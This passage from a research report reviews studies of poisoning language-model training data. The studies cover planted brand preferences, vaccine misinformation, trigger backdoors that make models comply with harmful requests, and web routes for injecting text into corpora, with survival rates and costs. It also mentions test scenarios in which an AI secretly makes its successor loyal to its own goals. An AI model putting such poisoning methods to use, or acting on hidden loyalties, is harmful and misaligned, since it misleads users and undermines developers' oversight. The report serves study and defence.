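Part of the drop may come from a change of layout, since Graf and colleagues tested the base models in the layout of their planted text but the tuned models in a chat layout. A tuned model might still prefer Boeing when given text that looks like the planted text. At 1.3 billion parameters, the unlabelled text, which looks least like a chat, left no effect after tuning (−0.3 points), while the labelled versions left 2.6 and 2.2. But in the two smallest models the unlabelled text left the largest effect, 9.0 and 7.7 points, which a change of layout can't explain.

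Tuning is also further training, and later training on other text makes a model lose some of what it learned earlier, as Chang and colleagues found with their invented facts. But the larger models kept less of the effect, whereas dilution alone should have left them with more, because their pretraining was up to twenty times longer and the tuning recipe was the same. Chang and colleagues also found that a larger model learned more from each exposure to a text, so the same tuning examples may have changed the larger models more.

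A third possibility is that larger models are better at learning which statements go with which kind of text. A model could learn that praise for Boeing is likely in certain web comments without becoming more likely to praise Boeing when it answers as an assistant. This would fit Adler and colleagues' finding that models rely more on context as training goes on, but nobody has tested this explanation on planted text.

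Learning to give balanced answers is a less likely explanation. The test compares the probabilities of two one-sided answers. A tuned model may well have learned to reply that both companies build good aircraft, but that would make both one-sided answers less probable without by itself changing which is more probable.

Researchers could help to separate these explanations by testing the tuned models in the original layout of the planted text. If the preference returned, tuning would only have hidden it, and a user's prompt might bring it out again. Otherwise, tuning would have erased it. Graf and colleagues report no such test, so their low scores for tuned models fit either explanation.

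### Medical misinformation

Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University tested poisoning with medical misinformation, where a wrong answer could injure someone. They published their results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They worked with the Pile, an open corpus that many developers have used. TechSpot reports that they picked 20 topics from each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications), and that the Pile contained more than 14 million references to these 60 topics. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the misinformation, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field with it.

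Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to repeat misinformation about the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful text about medical subjects that the planted articles did not cover. Some of the effect therefore resembles the case in the kettle example where the model became more willing to praise any kettle, rather than a change in what the model associates with one name.

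The researchers then reduced the amount of misinformation. Their main result, quoted by Tangermann in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, was that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The million tokens came from 2,000 generated articles, which cost $5 in total.

The "4.8% increase" could be in percentage points or relative to the clean model's rate. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10% of the time (an invented figure), the poisoned model's rate would be 14.8% on the first reading and about 10.5% on the second. TechSpot adds that over 7% of the poisoned model's answers were incorrect at this share, but measuring a shift would also require the clean model's error rate. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes the prompts as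 adversarial, meaning that they were designed to draw out harmful answers, so a patient with an ordinary question would probably have received such answers less often.

Alber and colleagues also estimated that matching this share in the training data of Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They scaled this up from the smaller experiment, assuming that an equal share has an equal effect. The cost covers only writing the articles, and getting them into a developer's corpus would be much harder.

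#### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Each benchmark covers a whole subject, so planting text about one topic leaves nearly all of the questions unaffected. If ten of a benchmark's 1,000 questions concerned vaccines and poisoning made a model get all ten wrong, its score would fall by at most one percentage point, which a developer would put down to chance.

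According to TechSpot, neither instruction tuning nor changes to the prompt did much to reduce the misinformation after training. This seems to contradict Graf and colleagues, who found that planted preferences largely disappeared after tuning. The two experiments differ in subject, in the form of the planted text and in how the researchers scored the models, so it is hard to attribute the disagreement to any one difference. Still, the conflicting results suggest that developers shouldn't count on instruction tuning to undo the effects of a poisoned corpus.

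#### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

As a remedy, the team proposed checking a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical terms joined by validated relations, such as that a certain drug treats a certain disease. Their program picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks up whether the graph supports the stated relation between them, and flags the passage if it does not. NYU Langone, the hospital system where senior researcher Eric Oermann works, says the check runs in near-real time on consumer hardware and works with any language model.

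In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and a little over 80% of the passages it flagged were harmful. How well it would work in practice depends on how common harmful passages are. If half the passages in the simulation were harmful, the check also flagged more than a fifth of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one passage in a hundred were harmful, which may be closer to the truth for an ordinary medical chatbot, about 96% of the flags would be false alarms.

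The check also works only for claims that a graph can contain, such as whether a drug treats a disease, a settled fact that experts can enter once. Whether Boeing looks after its customers better than Airbus is a matter of opinion, so no database could mark the planted answer as false. A check like this would therefore do little against the kettle maker's agent.

### Generated text about AI systems

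*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used far more planted text than any other study. It tested whether a language model learns how to behave from descriptions of AI in its training data. This fits the usual pattern of a target phrase and its associations. The target phrase is something like "AI assistant", the planted text describes how AI assistants act, and the prompt then identifies the model as one.

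The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 generate 4,174 test questions from writings and interviews about AI safety, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The researchers call actions like the second misaligned, and a model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the misaligned action. For 2,671 of the questions, they had language models generate documents about AIs in similar situations, including news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. On average, there were about 2,800 documents per question in which the AI behaves well and nearly as many in which it behaves badly.

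They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by midtraining, a shorter stage with 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. For some models, planted documents made up about 1% of the data in both stages, 5.5 billion tokens in all. Other models were trained on planted documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end, with about half a billion planted tokens per model. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then DPO.

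| Text about AI in the corpus | When | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | – | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Most of it filtered out | – | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Planted, AI behaves well | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Planted, AI behaves well | At the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Planted, AI behaves badly | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Planted, AI behaves badly | In midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% |
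| Planted, AI behaves badly | At the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a very large effect, and much of it remained after post-training. The models had learned more than the answers to particular questions, because the effect carried over to the 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. On those questions, the base model's rate of misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%.

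The mention-share rule would not have predicted a drop in the rate from 45% to 9%. The filter in the second row removed about 46.5 billion tokens of web text, so the 5 billion planted tokens in pretraining were perhaps a tenth of all the text about AI, or somewhat more if the filter also caught other subjects. But most web text about AI has nothing to do with the decisions in the test, whereas the planted documents described those decisions directly and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. Planted passages were therefore probably the large majority of those relevant to the test.

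Tice and colleagues also tried less direct text in the form of fiction, including classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. Adding these stories in midtraining was far less effective than adding the documents about specific decisions. The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story go to plot and scenery, and that their models may have been too small to apply lessons from everyday life to high-stakes choices.

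#### The reversal after post-training

Adding documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices only from 44.7% to 50.8%, and the rate did not change on questions that had no documents written for them. This is weak evidence that planted text made a model worse, because picking at random between the two actions would give 50%. The clean model also tended to choose whichever action came first, so the researchers asked every question in both orders to balance this out. Its score of 44.7% may therefore reflect uncertainty about how to choose as much as any tendency to misbehave.

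The evidence was much clearer when the same kind of documents came late in training. Base models reached 67.2% and 73.5%, well above chance, although they were trained on less than a tenth as much planted text. Chang and colleagues' work on forgetting suggests this was because less training followed in which the effect could fade.

After post-training, the model trained throughout on text about bad behaviour chose the misaligned action less often than the clean model did, 26.9% against 34.9%. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the gap was wider, 20.9% against 33.5%. Someone who had planted this text to make the model misbehave would have made it behave better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may help a model represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. They say they don't fully understand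 the result. The model's score had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although its training data still included as many planted documents as before, and they found no obvious mistake in their set-up to explain the drop.

Documents added late in training left the finished model about ten points worse than the clean one. But someone who plants text on the web can't choose which stage of training will include it, and ordinary web pages go mainly into the long first stage.

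Each of these results comes from a single training run, because a run cost about $35,000. The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but chance could explain part of the eight-point reversal. The models also only chose between two written actions, which does not show what they would do if they could act.

### The experiments compared

The table compares the main results. A positive shift means the model moved in the direction of the planted text, so a fall in misaligned choices counts as positive when the planted documents describe well-behaved AIs. All figures are in percentage points except Alber and colleagues' result.

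| Experiment | Model | Planted text | Shift in base model | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, products and facts | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | 100 million tokens (0.1%) | Examples only | Positive, on a chart ending at 25 |
| Graf and colleagues, companies | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.52 million tokens (0.001%) | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| Graf and colleagues, companies | 1.3 billion parameters | 5.2 million tokens (0.01%) | +18.7 | +3.3 |
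| Graf and colleagues, companies | 1.3 billion parameters | 52 million tokens (0.1%) | +19.0 | +2.6 |
| Alber and colleagues, vaccines | Trained on 100 billion tokens | 1 million tokens (0.001%) | Harmful content up 4.8% | Tuning did not repair the models |
| Tice and colleagues, AI behaves well | 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion tokens (1%) | +35.5 | +21.7 |
| Tice and colleagues, AI behaves badly, throughout | 6.9 billion parameters | 5.5 billion tokens (1%) | +6.1 | −8.0 |
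| Tice and colleagues, AI behaves badly, at the end | 6.9 billion parameters | 0.5 billion tokens (0.1%) | +28.8 | +10.8 |

The scores measure different things, so the attacks shouldn't be ranked by the size of the shift, but the fraction of each shift that survived post-training can be roughly compared. About 60% of the improvement remained in Tice and colleagues' models, compared with 14% of the preference for one company in Graf and colleagues' largest model at its highest share of planted text.

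The quantity of text does not explain this well. Tice and colleagues planted about 2 million tokens for each situation, while Graf and colleagues planted up to 52 million for a single pair of companies. Variety might explain it better, since Tice and colleagues used thousands of different documents for each situation and Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts for each pair. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in a finished model, varied documents helped the model apply a claim in new settings. If variety also helps a shift survive post-training, generated text matters more than its volume suggests, because a language model can easily write thousands of different documents.

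Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that variety isn't the whole explanation, since they also used only 40 exchanges per comparison and the effect survived both steps of post-training. Their planted text imitated several chat layouts, which may have helped. The test format probably mattered too. Tice and colleagues used two-choice questions at every stage and included multiple-choice practice in both midtraining and fine-tuning, so the layout never changed for their models as it did for Graf and colleagues' models.

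These results make it risky to extend any of the trends to the models people use. If the decline from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters continued, instruction tuning would remove planted preferences from a large commercial model almost completely. But effects survived in models about five times as large as Graf and colleagues' largest, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend with size. Slocum and colleagues' implanted claims mostly held up in a model with 70 billion parameters, but they were implanted after post-training, so no later training could have removed them.

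Commercial developers also train models in ways that none of these experiments copied. Zhang and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 14 tokens per parameter and Tice and colleagues' on about 80, whereas developers now often use many hundreds. None of the three studies that describe their post-training in detail used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now a large part of how developers train reasoning models. This training could weaken a planted preference, or leave it unchanged because none of the tasks involve Boeing.

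Outsiders can't afford to settle this by pretraining a commercial-sized model twice. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers help by adding small amounts of harmless planted text to their own large training runs, at several shares of the training data, and measuring how much of its effect remains in the finished model.

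## Does the number of planted documents matter, or their share?

Most of the pretraining experiments so far set the amount of planted text as a share of the training data. If share is what matters, a bigger corpus is harder to poison. A planter who needed 0.1% of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would have to get 5.9 billion tokens into the corpus, or nearly 12 million documents of 500 tokens each. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, a bigger corpus gives no protection, and it may even help the planter because it takes in more pages where planted text could be.

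Three quantities are easy to confuse. The poison count is the number of planted documents or tokens. The poison share is the fraction of the whole corpus that is planted text. The share of mentions is the fraction of passages containing the target phrase that are planted. Researchers have mostly argued about the count and the poison share, but the share of mentions may explain why they get different answers.

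### 250 documents at every size

The strongest evidence that the number matters, rather than the share, comes from the gibberish backdoor that Anthropic and its partners planted. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

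The trigger was a made-up tag. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the tag at the end, and measured how much the tag raised the perplexity of the continuation. They counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50, because the text had visibly broken down by that point. No model learned the backdoor from 100 planted documents, but models of every size learned it from 250 or 500, and by the end of training the tag raised their perplexity by more than 200.

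The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Models of every size also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after training on a similar number of the documents.

However, the models grew along with their corpora. Chang and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each exposure, which could have made up for the extra clean text. Only the runs with half and double the text changed the corpus size while keeping the model the same, and they covered just a fourfold range. A model might also forget more between planted documents when they are further apart. The 250 documents were about a billion tokens apart in the largest corpus but would be about 24 billion apart in Olmo 3's.

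### Ratio, order and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues varied the mixture more widely in an experiment that needed less compute. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from about halfway and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. The poison share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and at every share the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Packing many of them into the same training step, which would rarely happen with planted web pages, made each one less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour.

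The amount of clean text before the poison made no difference. The researchers took the model at three points, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and trained it only on poisoned examples at the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Each time, four steps were enough to give the backdoor a high success rate. Training on clean text afterwards weakened the backdoor slowly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of steps.

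The count also dominated in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a training set of $n$ examples, $\beta$ of them poisoned, this formula fitted the success rate:

$$\text{success}\approx0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit as well, but GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly. It needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn to switch to German at least 80% of the time, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more than the size of the set. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

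Poisoned examples worked best when they were scattered throughout the fine-tuning set. When they all came at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly undid their effect.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs. They also found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold, although their backdoor needed at least 750.

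None of these experiments tested a phrase that people already use. The made-up tag had essentially no other use in the corpus, so gibberish followed about 100% of its mentions in the training data of all 72 models, however much clean text the researchers added. The 250-document figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many documents it would take to outweigh the existing mentions of a name like "Boeing". Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents, and whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

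### Evidence that the fraction matters

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got the opposite answer when they tried to change a model's general attitude. They told one model to love a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then removed every answer that their filters flagged as referring to the subject, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The remaining answers looked harmless (one explained that an API is "a software intermediary"), but models trained on them often named Catholicism when asked for their favourite religion.

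To compare count and share, the researchers mixed the poisoned answers with clean ones. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers shifted a Gemma model about as much as a set of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Both sets were 40% poisoned, so doubling the count made little difference when the share stayed the same. This is a single comparison on one model, and the researchers lacked the resources to do enough runs to test it for statistical significance.

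It isn't clear how models pick up the attitude. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining which phrases go with which subjects, and so detect faint traces of an attitude from wording alone. This fits their finding that answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, carried far more of the effect than answers to narrower ones.

The fraction probably matters because no trigger sets the poisoned answers apart from the clean ones. Both kinds answer ordinary requests, so every clean answer pulls the model's general manner back towards neutral. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a clean document had almost no bearing on what the model should do after the trigger tag.

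Broad damage to a model also grows with the poison share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and found that perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of the share. But they compared models trained on equal amounts of text, so the count rose in proportion to the share, and their effects can't be separated.

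#### A minimum frequency

Research on pretraining also suggests that the share matters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into web text. When 320,000 biographies made up a quarter of the text or less, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from them. Recall began to improve only when they made up more than 30%. At 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

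Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited amount of information a model can store. In simplified form, suppose a fact comes up with frequency $f$ per token of training text. Storing one more bit of information about it lowers the average loss by about $f$ bits. Let $L(M)$ be the loss on all other text for a model with capacity $M$. Using the same space for other text lowers the loss by $-L'(M)$. The fact is therefore worth storing only if

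$$f>-L'(M)$$

A larger model gains less from extra capacity, so the threshold falls as models grow. Consistent with this, larger models in the experiments learned the biographies at lower shares.

The thresholds of 25 or 30% apply to hundreds of thousands of biographies together, each of which made up less than a millionth of the text. Gu and colleagues found that removing some of the biographies and repeating the rest more often made models remember more. Someone who plants a single claim needs only that claim to be frequent enough. Graf and colleagues' lowest poison share, 0.001% for one pair of companies, was more than ten times the share of each biography at the 25% level.

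### When clean text strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean text made a poison much stronger. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting lists contained no German words. Earlier work had shown that a copy of a model can pick up the original's habits even from data like this.

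A copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or none. This cut the share of poisoned lists from 100% to under 5%. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. More training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and even with twenty times as many of them, at most 4% of answers were in German.

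With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when none or all were.

A second experiment left out the number lists. The poisoned examples gave Michael 19th-century bird names, and the clean examples gave other users names still in use. After training on 600 poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B answered questions that mentioned Michael in a 19th-century manner about 8% of the time. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 72%.

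Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean examples remove an ambiguity. If every list comes with the name Michael, the model can't tell whether German goes with Michael or with lists of numbers. It tends to connect the habit with the lists, which make up most of each example, and ordinary questions contain no lists. Once it has seen many lists without Michael and without the habit, only the name is left as an explanation. The researchers express this in a simple regression model, where $T$ is the fraction of the habit that appears when a question contains the name:

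$$T=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that closely matches the poison. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. $T$ is 0.03 with 5,000 poisoned examples, no clean data, and the researchers' illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises $T$ to 0.76 if they closely match the poison, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated.

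Because of the term $c/n_p$, poisoning requires a minimum number of poisoned documents, and clean data can't make up for having fewer. In the number experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions and answers eliminated the effect, as the formula predicts.

Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on two small language models and an image classifier, so their result may not carry over to pretraining. If it does, a thousand neutral paragraphs about Oskell kettles would help the model connect planted praise of Tarnwick with that name instead of with kettles in general, and would not dilute the praise. Ordinary web text already contains plenty of such contrasting text, so a planter would seldom have to add it.

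### Competing mentions

Much of the disagreement disappears when one asks which clean text competes with the poison. Let $m$ be the number of planted mentions of a phrase, $N$ the size of the corpus, and $v$ the rate at which the phrase occurs in clean text. The corpus then has $vN$ clean mentions, and the share of mentions is

$$s=\frac{m}{m+vN}$$

For a made-up trigger, $v$ is practically zero and $s$ is 1 whatever the size of the corpus, so only the count can matter. For a famous name, $vN$ is much larger than $m$, so $s$ is close to $m/(vN)$, which is proportional to the poison share. A planter would then need ten times as many mentions to keep $s$ the same in a corpus ten times the size. The table uses invented rates and 250 planted mentions.

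| Phrase | Clean mentions in 100 million documents | Share of mentions | Clean mentions in 10 billion documents | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up trigger | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Tarnwick, a small brand | 10 | 96% | 1,000 | 20% |
| A famous brand | 10,000 | 2.4% | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

A little-known brand behaves like a trigger in a small corpus and more like a famous name in a large one.

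The experiments mostly fit this explanation. Souly et al. and Clarke et al. added clean text but kept the planted documents' share of mentions of the trigger or target phrase at or near 100%, and the clean text did not weaken the backdoor. Draganov et al. used no trigger or target phrase, so every clean answer competed with the planted ones, and the result depended on the planted fraction of the data.

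But the share of mentions can't be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues' models forgot the biographies of invented people, even though each biography was the only source of text about that person. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model only on documents about 40 false claims, so the poison share was always 100%. The model accepted false claims 8% of the time with one document per claim, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The rise came from the count or from the longer training that went with it. Perhaps the share of mentions limits how far planted text can shift an association, while the count and frequency determine how much of that shift the model learns.

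### The company preferences, recalculated

Graf and colleagues' models allow a partial test because "Boeing" and "Pfizer" are famous names. The researchers report the poison share but not the count, so the counts below are estimates that multiply each share by the model's total training tokens, at about 40 per parameter. Each row compares a small base model with a larger one trained on about as many planted tokens at a tenth of the poison share. Shifts are in percentage points.

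| Smaller model | Planted tokens | Shift | Larger model | Planted tokens | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 | +9.5 | 709 million | 284,000 | +11.1 |
| 150 million | 600,000 | +16.0 | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 |
| 65 million | 2.6 million | +18.6 | 709 million | 2.8 million | +17.6 |
| 150 million | 6.0 million | +20.1 | 1.3 billion | 5.2 million | +18.7 |

In the top row, models with nearly equal counts shifted by similar amounts despite the tenfold difference in poison share, which suggests that the count matters more. But the count alone does not explain the second row, where the larger model was trained on only 13% fewer planted tokens but shifted by 4.8 points less. Its lower poison share could explain this, but then the larger model in the top row should also have shifted less, and it shifted slightly more. With only 60 test questions and no published error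 bars, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Across the four rows, the larger models shifted by an average of 1.4 points less.

Poison share predicts the results less well, because the shift grew with model size even when the share stayed at 0.001%. Because every model's clean text came from the same source, the share of mentions was also roughly constant, so it can't explain the growth either. The number of planted documents could explain it, but so could model size. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same amounts of clean and planted text, and the backdoors worked more often in the larger models.

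The number of planted documents predicts the effect surprisingly well for names this famous. This may be because the test questions had the same layout as the planted text. Few ordinary web pages that mention Boeing contain a question in that layout about which of two companies is better, so the layout and question together may have acted somewhat like a trigger, with hardly any clean text to compete. If the question were worded differently, ordinary mentions of the companies might compete more with the planted text.

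Another difficulty is whether to count distinct documents or every repeated copy. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short texts thousands of times, whereas Souly and colleagues generated new gibberish for each document. Slocum and colleagues found that repeating a smaller set of documents worked well for plausible claims. For one implausible claim, however, using 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%, even though the total amount of training was the same, so a token count would not show the difference.

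### Separating the three quantities

An experiment could separate the effects of the three quantities by changing one at a time while keeping the model the same size. All planted mentions would be the same length and make the same claim in different words.

| Condition | Corpus, in tokens | Clean mentions | Planted mentions | Change from condition A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
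| B | 100 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 | Poison share falls to a tenth |
| C | 10 billion | 19,000 | 1,000 | Share of mentions falls from 50% to 5% |
| D | 100 billion | 10,000 | 10,000 | Poison count rises tenfold |

If only the poison share matters, the shift will be smaller in B than in A, and C and D will match A. If only the share of mentions matters, C alone will differ from A. If only the count matters, D alone will differ. By the reasoning above, the shift should shrink most in C, and it should grow in D only if 1,000 mentions are too few for the model to learn the claim fully.

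Researchers could test all four conditions with one training run on each corpus, instead of four separate models, by inventing several hundred brand names and giving each its own number of neutral and planted mentions. Names with only neutral mentions would show how much the longer training on the larger corpus changes the answers by itself. Using many names would also give much more precise results than asking many questions about three pairs of companies. The questions should differ in wording and layout from the planted text, or the test may again work like a trigger.

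The training requires a moderate amount of compute. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model on about 52 billion tokens in roughly nine hours, using four servers with Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, a run on 100 billion tokens would take about 17 hours.

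## Does planted text survive crawling and filtering, and what would stop it?

In the experiments that measured a shift, researchers added the planted text to the corpus themselves. Text planted on the open web would reach a corpus only if a crawler collected it, a text extractor kept it and the developer's filters did not remove it.

### Lapsed domains and timed edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate that an outsider could get material into real training datasets, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They described two routes and measured both without altering any data.

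One route is through datasets that contain links to images instead of the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images with their captions, and everyone who uses it has to download the images again. If a domain lapses, whoever buys it decides what later downloaders receive. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or in a similar dataset called COYO-700M, for $60 a year. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release because some of its domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect.

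The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets, answered every request with "not found", and logged who made it. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

This route matters less for text. Common Crawl stores a copy of each page when it fetches it, so a later owner can't change the archived copy.

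The other route goes through Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its published snapshots instead of crawling the site. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The program works through articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. They also found that about a third of undone edits had stayed up for more than an hour. From this they estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles. For other languages the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%, mainly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots.

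The researchers expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these figures. An attacker also can't tell which snapshot a developer will choose. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a 2025 model, on Wikipedia text from March 2023.

#### What the maintainers changed

After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. They also added an option to check these hashes to the most popular download program. The check stops the attack completely, but it also rejects images that someone has only resized or compressed. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and 1.1 million still matched the originals. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

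For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested visiting articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot while trusted editors' corrections come in. They estimated that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. They notified Wikipedia, but report no change to its snapshots.

Neither remedy suits Common Crawl, because nobody has a trusted earlier copy of the whole web to compare it with and no editor reviews every page. Any protection has to come from the developers who turn the archive into a corpus.

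### The HalfLife estimate

Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text would pass through such a process. They studied public comments, which let a person add text to pages that someone else owns. Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{text is extracted})\times P(\text{page passes filters})$$

They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and looked for signs of comment software, which they found on 3.4%. They replaced the real comments in stored copies of those pages with planted questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average, and posted nothing on real sites. They then ran the pages through Resiliparse, the program that extracted text for Olmo 3, and through Olmo 3's filters. The table applies their rates to 100,000 pages.

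| Stage | Rate | Pages left with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the archive | – | 100,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted text survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The last three rates multiply to 5.5%, and all the rates together to 0.13%. Removing duplicate documents made no difference because each comment was on a different page.

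Most of these losses are due to the page a comment is on and have little to do with the planted text. With their original comments, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% with the planted ones, a difference the researchers don't consider significant. Many pages fail the language filters because they are in other languages.

Planting text through advertisements on other people's pages fails at the extraction stage. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots filled, but three-quarters of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text is not part of the page. Where text did appear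 in the page itself, none of it came from an advertiser. The test covered only advertisements that networks place automatically. A sponsored article that the kettle maker pays a magazine to run is ordinary page text, so nothing at this stage would remove it.

### What the 0.13% is a share of

The denominator is all pages in the raw archive, including the 96.6% that have no comments. A comment already on a page when Common Crawl fetches it has a much higher chance of reaching the corpus, about 4% ($0.719\times0.055$).

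By the mention-share rule, a brand with 1,000 clean mentions in the corpus, 2% of them favourable, needs 960 planted ones to bring the favourable share to half. If 4% of planted comments survive, a campaign would have to post about 24,000, and all of them must stay up until a crawler comes. Graf and colleagues instead combined the 0.13% survival rate with the 250 documents that sufficed for a gibberish backdoor, and concluded that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. But they measured survival with short, fluent answers, and the several hundred random tokens in a backdoor document would probably do worse in the filters.

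They also point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 documents, 0.067%. This comparison assumes that the attacker reaches every page with comments, which would be about 75 million pages in an archive of 2.2 billion. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. Limiting the attacker to that fraction would reduce the 0.13% to 0.03%, less than half of Wikipedia's share.

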